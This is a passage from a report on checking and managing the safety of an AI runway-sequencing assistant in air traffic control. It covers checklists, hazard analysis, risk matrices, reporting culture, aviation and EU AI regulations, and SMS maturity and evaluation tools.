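| Monitoring, improvement and integration average at least 2.5 (main rule) | 49 (34.3%) |
| The same three average at least 2.25 | 63 (44.1%) |
| The same three average at least 2.75 | 32 (22.4%) |
| The same three average at least 2.5, and no dimension is below 2 | 43 (30.1%) |
| All five dimensions average at least 2.5 | 66 (46.2%) |

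Most conforming items fell short under every rule, so the result doesn't depend on one particular threshold. It does depend on Meridian, because Surve and colleagues wrote the company's documents themselves and put weaknesses into them. For example, nobody at Meridian monitors how well the AI performs in service, and the management system doesn't cover the network that carries the robots' stop messages. The study therefore shows that an organisation can conform on nearly every item while having little in place to support its answers, but not how often this happens in real organisations. All the rules also average ordinal scores, which is problematic, and no second assessor scored the items for comparison.

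A low score also means different things at different stages. An item can score low simply because there is no record of monitoring or improvement, even if the control works. A prototype in a simulator has no service record to monitor, so it would score low under these rules however good it was. For example, the tower's fourth question is whether controllers notice a lost connection. All twelve did, but nobody has yet arranged to track lost connections after launch. That gap is acceptable during simulator trials but would be a serious omission once the assistant goes live.

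*CEDAR-42001* matches effort to risk by giving each item a target maturity level, which is higher if a failure could do more physical harm or if the practice is critical for safety or security. An item that conforms but misses its target gets a recommendation to strengthen it. The method also identifies the "binding constraint", the score or rule that keeps a practice from reaching the next level. A tower could use both ideas by adding two columns to its checklist, one for the evidence that the next stage will require and one for what is still missing. Adding the stage of development matters because the targets in *CEDAR-42001* depend only on risk.

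The tower should also avoid reporting its answers as a percentage. A result of "89.9% conforming" sounds good, but seven of Meridian's items were major failures, including problems with how the robots perceive and decide. Also, 127 of the 159 items concerned governance of the whole organisation, so a company could do very well on those and badly on the 32 that concern the robots and the people supervising them.

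*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) is harsher about checklists. It grades methods for auditing AI from 0 to 5 and puts static checklists, with PDFs and signed statements as evidence, at Level 1, just above Level 0, where nobody has defined a process. At Level 2, a method defines risks, controls and roles, but people still collect most of the evidence by hand. At Level 3, software can read some of the evidence. At Level 4, evidence flows in continuously and software tests it against set thresholds. Level 5 adds sharing between organisations and audits by autonomous AI agents.

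Lupo and colleagues graded thirteen existing methods separately on governance, operations and audit, and did not let a strong grade in one make up for a weak grade in another. None of the thirteen combined all three well enough for continuous assurance. The European Union's list of questions on trustworthy AI, which EASA adapted for aviation, belongs to a group of methods that did fairly well on governance but scored 0 for audit because they don't define how to carry one out. Lupo and colleagues' new framework reached Level 4, but they designed both the framework and the scale.

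The scale grades methods of assurance, so Level 1 is not a grade for a team that uses a checklist. Lupo and colleagues also designed it for companies that run large numbers of AI agents, some of which exist for only seconds, and no human reviewer could keep up with them. The tower has one assistant and can control when the software changes.

More importantly, continuous data can miss what a human factors specialist wants to know. Under the silence rule, a log records no key press followed by a new order, whether the controller agreed with the change or never saw it. The simulator test in which controllers named the next two aircraft from memory could distinguish these cases. Its results would probably end up in a PDF, and Lupo and colleagues are right that such a document goes out of date, so the tower needs to repeat the test when the assistant changes. An automatic log can help by showing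 when the pattern of vetoes shifts.

### A hazard that the tower's questions miss

Checklists cover one item at a time, but some hazards come from a sequence of events in which each step looks acceptable. Hazard analysis is better at finding these hazards because the analyst follows what happens between the person and the machine.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a five-step method. The analyst draws a diagram with a lane for each team member, showing who does what and when. An interaction is any point where information crosses from one lane to another. For each interaction, the analyst adapts a general list of possible failures to the system, then traces their causes backwards and their effects forwards through the diagram.

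The general list has a machine part and a human part. The machine part covers accuracy, bias, variability, stability, uncertainty and robustness. Stability here means that a small change in the input produces only a small change in the output. In the human part, the analyst considers whether people will use the output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or stop using it.

The worked example closely resembles the tower's assistant. An invented AI system recommends where to fit an extra aircraft into a landing sequence. The idea came from an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. The failures in the analysis include a recommended sequence that keeps changing and one that the controller can't understand in time. If such failures recur, the controller may give up on the system or accept its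 recommendations without understanding them.

In that example, a controller who ignores the system only loses its help, because nothing happens until the controller chooses an option. But under the tower's silence rule, a controller who tires of the assistant's suggestions and stops looking at them accepts every one. Tracing the failure forwards reveals this hazard, which none of the tower's five checklist questions covers.

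Some illustrative figures show how large it could be. Suppose two arrivals are almost level, and one would reach the runway two seconds before the other. They can't land two seconds apart, so the controller has told one pilot to slow down and has settled the order. The assistant recalculates every 20 seconds, and its estimate of the two-second difference has a random error with a standard deviation of five seconds. Each time the estimate comes out the wrong way round, the assistant starts a countdown to swap the two aircraft. If *Z* is a standard normal variable, the probability of this at each update is

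P(*Z* < −2/5) ≈ 0.34

Over five minutes there are 15 updates, so the controller faces about five attempts to swap the same two aircraft. Suppose the developers have fixed the problem with radio calls, and controllers now stop 95% of bad changes, as the requirement demands. The chance that at least one swap gets through is still

1 − (1 − 0.34 × 0.05)<sup>15</sup> ≈ 23%

The strips would then show one order while the pilots flew the other. Because the tests measured success for each change, the review team could have answered yes, with good evidence, to both the question about noticing changes and the question about stopping them, even though nobody had considered how many times the same change might come back.

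Larwood and colleagues mention hysteresis, a standard remedy for unstable outputs that requires more than a tiny difference before the output switches. If the assistant proposes a swap only when it estimates that the new order is better by at least ten seconds, the probability of a proposal at each update falls to about 0.008, and the chance that a swap gets through in five minutes falls to about 0.6%. However, the assistant will sometimes keep an order that is up to ten seconds worse. The calculation also treats the errors at successive updates as independent. Real errors would tend to persist, so the proposals would come in clusters, and a controller who has just vetoed the same swap three times may be less alert for the fourth. The developers would have to test the new rule in the simulator.

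System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an older and more widely used method, can find the same kind of problem. The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what, then considers how each control action could be unsafe: someone might take it when they shouldn't, fail to take it, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Kopeikin and colleagues cite a drone example in which software revises its plans so often that the operator never finishes reviewing them.

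STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) has been extended to cover combinations of actions by several controllers, human or automated. In an airport tower, for example, a controller may clear a KLM departure for take-off while an AI assistant is moving a British Airways arrival ahead of it. Either action could be reasonable by itself, but together they are dangerous. A checklist with one question about the controller's clearances and another about the assistant's changes could get two correct answers and miss the conflict between the two actions.

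The number of combinations grows quickly. If two controllers can each take or not take two actions, there are 16 combinations, and with four actions each there are 256, before any differences in timing. Kopeikin and colleagues developed an algorithm to manage this growth and automate part of the work, but people still have to judge which combinations are dangerous. That is one reason to keep the checklist. Hazard analysis also takes longer and needs somebody trained in it, and its results depend on the diagram. An analyst who forgets that controllers hand over to each other at the end of a shift will find no hazards in the handover, whereas a checklist might include a question about it. Larwood and colleagues say their list of failures is not exhaustive, and they don't compare their method with a checklist.

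A practical approach is to use the checklist for the whole system and hazard analysis for the few interactions where a mistake could reach the runway. The results can then be used to add questions to the checklist. After the analysis above, the tower would add, "How often can the assistant propose the same swap after a controller has rejected it?" The next airport to use the checklist would get that question without repeating the analysis.

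Both methods will miss some hazards because nobody has thought of them. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi stopped, then carried out a programmed manoeuvre to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, and remote staff could not intervene before it had finished. Pulling over after a collision is normally a safety feature, so a reviewer using a checklist might have counted it in the system's favour. When Surve and colleagues applied their 159 questions to the public record of the accident, they could assess only 51, and found a failure to conform on 50 of those. But they already knew what had gone wrong, so this is little evidence that the questions would have exposed the danger beforehand.

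A longer list does not answer this objection well, because people can only add what they have already imagined. The tower would do better to spend part of each review working without the list. Controllers could spend an hour in the simulator without a script, trying to make the assistant fail while the developers watch silently.

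## How a checklist works inside a safety management system

In a safety management system (SMS), a "no" on a checklist is recorded as a hazard and assigned an owner, and the change can't go ahead until a manager with enough authority has accepted the remaining risk. Without an SMS, a review team may describe a serious problem well in a document that nobody reads again. The answers mainly inform risk management, but they also affect what the organisation monitors later and what it teaches its staff.

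### Western Australia's tool for petroleum sites

Western Australia's Department of Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety publishes a checklist that works this way, the *Human factors self-assessment guide and tool for safety management systems* (2021). It is for petroleum operators and major hazard facilities, such as plants that store large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Its 77 items cover how well an operator has built human factors into its whole SMS. None mentions AI, but most would apply to a site that introduced it. The examples below are shortened.

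| Part | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Managing human reliability | 10 | Do staff regularly review the controls for safety-critical tasks? |
| Usable procedures | 7 | Do the people who do the work help to write the procedures? |
| Training and competence | 6 | Does refresher training cover rare but critical tasks? |
| Staffing and workload | 6 | Does the operator check staffing when operations change? |
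| Management of change | 6 | Does the process identify events that could make competency profiles out of date? |
| Safety-critical communications | 6 | Can staff report concerns without fear of retribution? |
| Designing for people | 12 | Does the alarm system recognise different operating states? |
| Fitness for work | 9 | Does the policy cover fatigue? |
| Health and safety culture | 8 | Do managers actively promote the reporting of near misses? |
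| Maintenance, inspection and testing | 7 | Are there clear criteria for returning equipment to service? |

For each item, the assessor ticks a level from 1 (Initial) to 5 (Optimised), notes the evidence and adds comments. The levels closely follow the capability maturity model from software engineering. At level 3, an operator has its own procedures and meets minimum health and safety expectations, but has few ways of learning from the results. Level 4 corresponds to good practice in the industry and level 5 to best practice. The ratings describe maturity rather than legal compliance, so level 3 on every item doesn't show that an operator has obeyed the law. The tool has no total score or pass mark, which avoids adding up ordinal grades.

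The Department of Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety recommends combining interviews, documents and observation of people at work. In a control tower, an assessor might read the procedure for pending changes, ask a controller how it works, and then watch a busy hour. Finding a mismatch between the three would help the airport more than another signed policy would.

The checklist connects to the SMS through a corrective action plan, which senior leaders endorse. The plan sorts actions into immediate, short-term, mid-term and long-term, and gives each a responsible person, a completion date and a review date, but it has no column for risk. A rating of 2 for welfare checks looks the same on the form as a 2 for emergency alarms, although one may be far more dangerous. An operator therefore has to copy its low ratings into its hazard log before it can decide what to fix first.

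### From a change request to a failed item

In the tower, the assessment starts with a change request. Suppose the developers have solved the problem with radio calls, and the airport now wants to run the sequence assistant on live traffic. EU Regulation 2017/373 makes the air traffic control provider responsible for validating and approving a digital assistant under its existing SMS, according to the SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), to which the British and Spanish aviation regulators contributed.

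The change request gives the software version, the hours of use, and the conditions the developers trained and tested the neural network for. The conditions are the easiest to forget. EASA calls the conditions in which a system is meant to work its "operational domain", and suggests that regulators ask early where its boundaries lie and what the system should not be used for.

The figures in the rest of this example are illustrative. The developers trained the network on data with up to 40 landings and take-offs an hour on a dry or wet runway, but none in snow. In snow, aircraft take longer to slow down and leave the runway, so the gaps the assistant plans are too small.

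The human factors specialist, a developer and two controllers answer the checklist. One item is, "Can the controller tell when the assistant is outside its trained conditions?" To answer it, twelve controllers each work through five simulated periods with unusual conditions, which they are not warned about. They recognise the problem within two minutes in 21 of the 60 periods, or 35%. The target was 90%, so the answer is "no". The group notes in its justification that nothing on the screen changed in any of the periods, so the developers know to start with the screen.

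People from outside the project, in the tower's case the safety manager and a controller from another unit, then review the answers. They should spend most of their time on the "yes" answers, because a mistaken "yes" ends the enquiry, while a mistaken "no" only causes extra work. They also check that every "not applicable" has a reason and every "to be decided" has a date. In the EU, the provider must also notify its aviation authority of the planned change, and the authority may decide to review the change before live use.

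### From a "no" to a rated hazard

A "no" answer on the checklist means there is a gap in the design or the evidence. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, so the team has to work out what the gap could cause before adding an entry to the hazard log.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The assistant changes the order outside its trained conditions, and the controller doesn't know |
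| Causes | No snow in the training data; no check on whether conditions are in range; no sign on the display |
| Possible outcomes | Less than the required spacing; two aircraft on the runway at once |
| Existing controls | The veto key; the controller's view of the runway |
| Source | The failed checklist item, the simulator test and software version 2.4 |
| Owner | Head of tower operations |
| Status | Open; blocks live use |

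Each hazard needs an owner who can change how the tower works, which rules out the specialist who found the problem. The team should record which checklist items revealed the hazard, because several failed items may lead to the same one and a later reviewer will need to know which to test again. The team should also log any item marked "to be decided" if the missing answer could conceal a serious problem.

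Next, the team estimates how often the hazard would cause harm. The airport has about 20 days of snow a year. In the simulator, the assistant made about six bad changes per snowy day, or 120 a year, and controllers missed one in five of them. So about 24 wrong orders a year would take effect. The controllers and the safety manager judge that one in eight of these orders would leave two aircraft with less than the required spacing, or about three a year. They judge that one in 200 would put two aircraft on the runway at the same time, or about one every eight years.

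The tower's risk matrix turns these frequencies into ratings.

| How often | Extra workload or delay | Less than the required spacing | Two aircraft on the runway at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than once a year | Medium | High | High |
| Once in 1 to 10 years | Low | Medium | High |
| Once in 10 to 1,000 years | Low | Low | Medium |
| Less often | Low | Low | Low |

Both outcomes get a high rating. The figure of one in 200 is little more than an informed guess, so the team should check whether it affects the decision. If it were one in 2,000, two aircraft would be on the runway at once about every 83 years, which is only a medium risk. But the spacing problem would still be rated high, so the tower would have to act either way.

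The developers add a monitor that compares the weather, the runway's condition and the traffic with the range the assistant was trained on. Outside that range, the assistant stops changing the order, and the controller sees a banner with an instruction to sequence by hand. Telling controllers to be careful in snow would be easier, but in the Western Australian tool, a preference for engineering controls over human intervention is a sign of good practice. That preference makes sense here because most controllers failed to recognise unusual conditions by themselves.

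On recorded traffic, the monitor catches 95% of the periods outside the range, which leaves six bad changes a year instead of 120. If controllers still miss one in five, two aircraft would be on the runway at once about every 170 years. However, controllers may come to rely on the banner and watch less closely when it is absent. If they then missed two in five, this would happen about every 83 years. The runway risk is medium in both cases, and so is the risk to spacing.

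The monitor also creates a new hazard because it hands sequencing back to the controller in snow, when the tower is likely to be under the most strain. This hazard needs its own log entry and controls, such as manual practice every autumn and a warning when snow is forecast.

The team then repeats the simulator test. Controllers now recognise 57 of the 60 periods, and the answer for version 2.5 becomes "yes". No banner had appeared in the three periods they missed. Three cases are too few to prove that controllers have stopped checking for themselves, but the team should note the pattern beside the "yes".

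### Accepting the remaining risk and watching it

Someone still has to decide whether a medium risk is tolerable. The current text of Annex 19, the international standard on safety management, requires an organisation to define which levels of management may make such decisions (ICAO, *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19*, 2025). In this tower, the tower manager can accept a low risk and the director of operations a medium one, but nobody can accept a high risk. The project manager has no say because the project's deadline depends on the decision. The director's acceptance covers only version 2.5 and expires after a year.

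The tower also needs a safety performance indicator for the hazard. This indicator is the number of periods in which the assistant kept changing the order in conditions it wasn't trained for. An engineer identifies these periods each month by comparing the assistant's log with weather and traffic records.

The monitor should miss about one snowy day a year, so the count will usually be zero. Even at twice that rate, there would be a 14% chance of seeing no misses in the first year. A zero in June is no evidence of how often the monitor misses snowy days. With numbers this small, the safety manager should investigate every miss rather than wait for a trend.

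### When to repeat the checklist

*Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (National Academies, 2024) points out that monitoring in service can undermine the assumptions behind an earlier risk assessment, and that the organisation should then redo the assessment. This only works if somebody wrote the assumptions down. The tower's log should include the assumed 20 snowy days a year, so that a winter with 35 prompts a new rating.

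A full repeat after every small event would wear everybody out, so the tower links each trigger to part of the list.

| Trigger | What the tower repeats |
|---|---|
| A new software version | The items on trained conditions, typical mistakes, and noticing and stopping bad changes |
| New traffic, procedures or runway layout | The item on trained conditions, then any item whose evidence came from the old conditions |
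| An incident, or a case counted by the indicator | The items linked to that hazard, and its risk rating |
| The loss of several experienced controllers | The items on training, staffing and manual sequencing |
| The end of the year's acceptance | A sample of the "yes" answers and every "not applicable" |
| Use at another airport | The whole list |

A change of airport is the trigger most likely to cause an argument, because the supplier will point to a good record elsewhere that may not carry over. The UK regulator noted that SafeTeam's assistant for controllers who manage aircraft en route did not allow for differences in procedures between regions such as London and Scotland, or in controllers' experience.

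### What AI strains

An SMS works best when people can explain why equipment fails. If a radio fails because of a worn connector, staff log the cause and a technician replaces similar connectors. With a neural network, the developers may know only that it plans poor gaps in certain traffic. EASA notes that the behaviour of such systems depends heavily on data and is hard to describe fully through the usual chain of requirements. The tower can still log and control the hazard without knowing its cause, as it did by switching the assistant off in snow, but it can't be sure that it has found every condition in which the same problem occurs.

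Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers opaque "black box" systems unsuitable. A ban would be simple to enforce, but it might exclude a system that performs well within clear limits and allow one that gives a plausible explanation for a bad decision. Knowing reliably when to ignore the assistant is more useful to tower controllers than knowing how it works.

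AI can also change in ways that an SMS may not detect. An update from the supplier should trigger management of change, provided the supplier announces it. Performance can also drift while the software stays the same, for instance because an airline introduces a new type of aircraft. Nobody has proposed a change to the assistant, so only monitoring in service can reveal the problem. At the stage of development that the UK regulator reviewed, SafeTeam's en-route tool could not detect such drift and did not show how uncertain its forecasts were. Controllers could have kept using the forecasts as they became less reliable.

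The supplier and the operator also share some hazards, and neither can estimate the risk alone because each has only part of the information. For example, the developers know the range of the training data, while the airport knows how often it snows.

The National Academies committee concludes that a company that outsources parts and labour keeps the safety risk that comes with them, and gives two examples from conventional aviation. In 1996, a maintenance contractor delivered 144 expired oxygen generators to the airline ValuJet without proper safety caps, and with labels that led the airline's staff to think they were empty. The generators started a fire in the cargo hold of Flight 592, and the aircraft crashed. In the second example, workers had to remove critical bolts from the door plug on a Boeing 737 Max 9 to repair damage to a supplier's part, and the companies involved failed to pass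 on that the bolts had to be put back.

It recommends "layered" safety management, in which the main organisation makes sure that its suppliers' work also meets its own safety processes. The airport could write much of this into the contract, requiring the supplier to disclose the conditions covered in training, announce every update in advance, share its test results and report problems at other airports. A supplier with many customers may refuse some of these terms, and a small airport has little power to insist. The airport can still decline to install an update it has not assessed if the contract lets it keep the old version.

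Liability is less settled. SafeTeam found no formal agreement on how developers, providers and controllers share accountability for its en-route tool, and notes that liability currently falls on the controller who makes the decision. A hazard log can't resolve who is liable, but it can show who knew about a problem and who accepted it.

### Proposals from 2026

Two conference papers from 2026 propose ways to adapt safety management to AI, and neither tested its proposal. Ziakkas and colleagues pair typical hazards with controls. They suggest continuous validation for a gradual loss of accuracy, a clearer policy for unclear authority, better data management for skewed data, and training and stricter operating procedures for automation bias. The last pairing is the weakest because it does not change the design.

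They also propose a framework called FAIR³, which stands for functionality, authority, information, responsibility and resilience. It mainly helps an organisation check whether these fit together. In the tower, the controller has the responsibility and, through the veto, the authority. In snow, the first version of the assistant did not provide the information the controller needed to exercise either well. FAIR³ would have been a reasonable way to find that mismatch, but the checklist item was too.

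Ziakkas and colleagues say they have demonstrated that an SMS is the most appropriate way to manage these risks. Their theoretical method can't support this, because they didn't compare an SMS with any alternative. They cite Turkish Airlines, Lufthansa Group and Sky Express as companies that have planned or begun to use AI analysis in their safety management, but they don't claim that these examples apply generally. One of the three researchers works at Sky Express.

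Henneberry, Ziakkas and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to tiredness in *The Role of Fatigue Risk Management Systems (FRMS)*. An FRMS manages fatigue using data on people's performance as well as limits on working hours. The paper's main contribution is to show how familiar fatigue hazards could change when AI takes over routine work. A long shift could become a long period of passive monitoring, and people working at night could be tempted to rely on the AI when they are least alert. A busy period may begin with the AI suddenly handing over to a person who has had little to do.

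These predictions are plausible and directly relevant to the tower. Henneberry and colleagues suggest indicators such as variation in reaction times and the delay before a person intervenes. They checked the framework only for consistency with existing research and regulation, and acknowledge the lack of operational data as a limitation. An airport could run a first test cheaply by comparing how quickly controllers veto bad changes in the first and last hours of a simulated night shift.

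### Reporting and the fear of blame

The hazard log depends on people reporting what goes wrong, and AI gives them two new reasons to keep quiet. Controllers may be accused of trusting a machine blindly if they let a bad change through, or have to explain why they ignored correct advice if they reject a good one. Either decision can look careless after an incident, when everyone knows which choice was right.

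Treating the two mistakes equally sounds fair but would make the tower less safe. Suppose letting a bad change through is 50 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, which usually costs only a short delay. If *p* is the chance that a change is bad, the controller should veto it when

50*p* > 1 − *p*

which means whenever *p* is above about 2%. If managers reprimand both mistakes equally, a controller who wants to avoid trouble will veto only when *p* is above 50%. Many doubtful changes would go through as a result. The airport should therefore make it clear that nobody will face discipline for an honest veto, even if it turns out to have been unnecessary.

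Such a rule could go in the organisation's safety policy, which under ICAO's Annex 19 must indicate which behaviour is unacceptable and when disciplinary action would not apply. The tower's policy could state that following or rejecting the assistant is never misconduct in itself. An investigator would look at what the controller could see and how much time there was, and would also have to ask whether the controller knew about the change, since the log doesn't show that.

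States must protect voluntary safety reports from use in disciplinary, civil, administrative and criminal proceedings, but for mandatory reports this is only a recommendation. The protection also has exceptions, for example when the facts suggest gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime. An airport therefore can't honestly promise its controllers complete immunity, but before the assistant goes live it should promise not to use the veto log in performance reviews.

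Some events also go unreported because nobody sees them as a safety matter. Ziakkas and colleagues warn that staff may regard odd AI behaviour as a technical fault rather than an operational one. A controller who sees the assistant swap the same two aircraft four times may mention it to a technician and forget it. A short form can prevent this if it has fields for the software version, the proposed change, what the controller did and whether the traffic was unusual. The safety manager can then send the supplier a copy with the names removed.

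A rise in reports after launch may mean only that controllers trust the process. A fall may mean that the assistant has improved or that people have given up on reporting. Comparing the reports with the log helps distinguish the two. If the log contains many repeated swaps and nobody has reported one, the tower has a reporting problem.

### What the law requires

The main rules in force require organisations to control risks or make oversight possible, but largely let them choose the method. None of these rules requires an operator to complete a checklist on human-AI teamwork.

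| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Relevant duty | Teamwork checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO Annex 19, Amendment 2 | Applicable since 26 November 2026 | An SMS that identifies hazards and manages change | Not required |
| US Part 5 | In force | Risk management for new and revised systems | Not required |
| EASA's AI rules | Proposed | Specifications for trustworthy AI | Questions in guidance only |
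| EU AI Act | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Design that allows effective human oversight | Not required |

ICAO's standards bind states, which then impose them on airlines, air traffic control providers, larger airports and others, though a state can notify ICAO that its national rules differ. Under the amended Annex 19, an organisation must include its internal and external interfaces when it looks for hazards, which would cover the tower's dealings with its software supplier. It must also check that its risk controls work. Considering human performance when setting up an SMS is only a recommendation.

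Part 5 of the US aviation regulations requires airlines, charter and air-tour operators, and certain manufacturers to apply risk management when they introduce or revise a system, develop a procedure, or find a hazard or a weak control in operation. Introducing an AI assistant or later updating it could therefore require an assessment. Since a 2024 revision, a company that finds a hazard in its operating environment must also notify any organisation it works with that could address the hazard. Part 5 doesn't cover the FAA's control towers, which have a separate SMS.

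EASA has proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), it published them in November 2025, opened a three-month consultation, and plans a second proposal in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA intends to amend rules including those on air traffic services, controllers' licences and ground equipment, so the tower could eventually face new duties under all three. In the meantime, the tower's existing duties under Regulation 2017/373 apply.

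EASA also wants the amount of evidence to depend on how far people rely on an AI system. An AI tool whose output people rely on in safety-related work should be formally qualified, but it may not need to be if somebody fully and independently checks that output. By that logic, the silence rule should increase the evidence required for the tower's assistant.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The tower's failed checklist item concerned much the same abilities. A design that gives a controller a veto key but no sign that the assistant is operating beyond its limits would be hard to reconcile with the article.

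The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to both the AI Act and the EU's basic aviation regulation. The adopted version came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The earlier date applies to sensitive uses listed in the Act, and the later one applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

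Neither date automatically creates an oversight duty for the tower, because in civil aviation these requirements take effect through aviation rules. SafeTeam's analysis of a drone tool treats the tool as high-risk under the Act's list of critical infrastructure, which would make the requirements apply more directly. That classification is doubtful, because the list includes road traffic and gas supply but not air traffic. A gas supplier that uses AI as a safety component in its network has a much clearer reason to prepare for December 2027. The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for defence, so armed forces have to set their own requirements.

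## Judging whether the safety management system is good enough

Two control towers can give the same honest answers to the same checklist and get very different protection from it. The answers help only if staff report problems, each problem gets an owner who can act, and the owner fixes it. As an illustration, if each of these steps succeeds 90% of the time in the first tower, it fixes about 73 of every 100 problems. If staff in the second tower report half the problems, managers assign 80% of those to somebody with enough authority, and the owners fix 60% of what they receive, that tower fixes 24. A longer checklist would give the second tower more problems to log without making it better at fixing them.

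Assessors therefore grade the SMS as well as the answers. This is reasonable because having an SMS guarantees little. *Introducing the Extended Safety Fractal* (Accou and Reniers, 2020) reports that most high-risk industries require an SMS, but that critics often find it bureaucratic, detached from a company's main work and at odds with local practice. The paper still favours keeping the SMS and measuring it better.

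### Present, suitable, operating, effective

The *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool* (2019) sets out a four-part test that aviation regulators use. It was published by SM ICG, a group of 18 aviation authorities that includes the FAA and EASA. Their inspectors can apply the test to each process in an SMS, and companies can use it to assess themselves.

| Grade | What the assessor needs to see | For a reporting system |
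|---|---|---|
| Present | The SMS documents describe the process | A confidential system with feedback and deadlines |
| Suitable | The process fits the organisation's size, complexity and risks | All staff can reach it and use it easily |
| Operating | People use the process and it produces an output | Staff send reports, and somebody analyses and answers them on time |
| Effective | The process achieves its purpose and improves safety | Staff trust it, and managers act promptly on good reports |

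Before approving an SMS, the regulator checks that every process is present and suitable, which it can do mostly from documents. Once the SMS has had time to become established, the regulator expects its processes to be operating and issues a formal finding against any that are not. If a process is operating but not effective, SM ICG advises inspectors to suggest improvements without issuing a finding.

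Suitability is the hardest of the four to define in advance. EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* (2017) describes what the other three grades look like for each process but leaves suitability blank, because it depends on the organisation. The company has to explain why its process is suitable, and the authority then assesses that explanation. A process that was graded suitable can also stop being suitable when the work changes. For example, a reporting form that suited a tower before it had an AI assistant may have no place to enter what the assistant proposed.

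An undocumented process can't count as present, so it can't count as effective either. This rule is reasonable because undocumented good practice could end when one engineer changes jobs, as long as nobody treats a document as proof that the process is followed. It still seems harsh on a small tower where controllers phone the developer about every odd sequence and get it fixed within days. That tower may well be safer than one with a better manual. EASA, which updated its tool in 2023, warns users not to treat it as a checklist and notes that a compliant organisation isn't necessarily a safe one.

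### Reports of wrong runway sequences

The figures in this example are illustrative. Before the sequence assistant goes live, the tower's SMS manual describes a confidential form for reporting wrong runway sequences, including those the controller stopped in time, and sets a ten-day limit for replies. The process is therefore present. It is also suitable, because the form takes two minutes to complete, opens at every controller's desk and fills in the software version automatically. An inspector could approve the process before anyone has sent a report.

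Six months later, controllers on every shift have used the form. They have sent 18 reports, and the safety office has analysed and answered all of them within ten days. The process is operating, and the tower's own figures for it look perfect.

An engineer then compares the assistant's log with radar recordings and finds 60 wrong sequences in the same six months.

| | Wrong sequences | Reported |
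|---|---|---|
| Controller stopped the change | 57 | 18 (32%) |
| Change took effect | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 18 (30%) |

The safety office received no reports of the three most serious cases, but this does not show that controllers hid them. If every wrong sequence had a 32% chance of being reported, all three would go unreported by luck about a third of the time. The controllers may also not have noticed that the order was wrong.

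Eleven of the 18 reports described the same fault: the assistant keeps proposing a swap that the controller has already rejected. The safety office thanked each controller and noted the problem, but it didn't send the reports to the supplier, and the fault was as common in the sixth month as in the first. The process is therefore present, suitable and operating, but not effective.

Under SM ICG's guidance, the regulator would not issue a finding. The airport needs a stricter rule of its own, such as refusing to use the assistant in busier hours until reports lead to repairs. It should also give one manager the duty and the authority to get reported faults fixed. SM ICG advises choosing indicators because they are important, not because they are easy to measure. The share of replies sent on time is easy to measure, but the tower would learn more from the share of wrong sequences that controllers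 report and from how often faults recur after being reported.

### Three maturity models

Maturity models use longer scales and describe each step in more detail. *Assessing and Advancing Safety Management in Aviation* (Stroeve, Smeltink and Kirwan, 2022) presents one for aviation, the SMS Maturity Assessment and Refinement Tool (SMART). It combines older questionnaires from EASA, the air traffic industry and Shell with newer ideas from human factors research. The article gives the total number of topics as 34 but lists 32: nine on safety policy, six on risk management, nine on safety assurance and eight on safety promotion.

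Each topic has five levels, from A for little or nothing to E for practice well beyond the requirements. One topic is how an organisation deals with differences between its procedures and the way people work. At level A, managers deny that any differences exist. At level C, staff can report them and the organisation keeps records. At level E, the organisation learns from them systematically and updates its procedures. In the tower, assessing this topic could reveal a workaround that controllers have invented for the assistant and never written down.

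Respondents choose a letter for each topic and explain their choice. A safety manager can do this alone. In the fuller version, safety staff and other managers answer separately, independent analysts compare the results, and everyone discusses the differences in a workshop. Collecting separate answers is sensible because a single agreed answer can hide disagreement. If the head of training picks D for a topic and the shift managers pick B, the tower learns that they see the topic differently, which it might not have learned if they had agreed on C.

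Levels from different tools are hard to compare. In SMART, only level E requires a process for giving feedback to people who report problems, while SM ICG requires one before a reporting system counts as present. A supplier that advertises a high grade should therefore show the wording that defines it.

Britain's railways have used a maturity model since 2011. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), their regulator, describes the current version, RM3, in *The Risk Management Maturity Model* (2019). RM3 applies five levels, adapted from the capability maturity model, to 26 criteria such as leadership, change management and incident investigation. ORR's inspectors and rail companies both use it. Crossrail, the project that built a new railway across London, describes how a new rail organisation chose RM3 in 2015 to assess itself.

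RM3 assessors interview people at various levels of the organisation, read documents and watch work on site. They consider how consistent, plentiful, good and recent the evidence is. If the evidence for one criterion supports several maturity levels, they choose the most common level. ORR tells organisations never to merge the 26 results into an overall level. It puts more weight on how the SMS works day to day than on how it is documented.

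Taking the most common level avoids averaging ordinal grades, but it can still hide a wide spread. An annex to ORR's *Annual report of health and safety on Britain's railways 2024 to 2025* lists one assessed level of 2 for the written SMS, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 4. A tower with an excellent day shift and a careless night shift could get a similar result, and its managers would need to see both ends of the range. A company's grade could also drop without its practice getting worse, because the 2019 edition of RM3 moved some evidence up or down a level.

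*Developing Human Factors Maturity®* (Edmonds, 2019) describes the third model, the Human Factors Maturity Model, which the Keil Centre, a consultancy, began to develop in 2014 at the request of Duke Energy International. The model covers 12 elements, including fatigue, staffing, procedures and equipment design. A consultant gives a group from the company five cards for each element, one per maturity level, and the group agrees on the card that best describes the company's arrangements. The group then picks three elements to improve.

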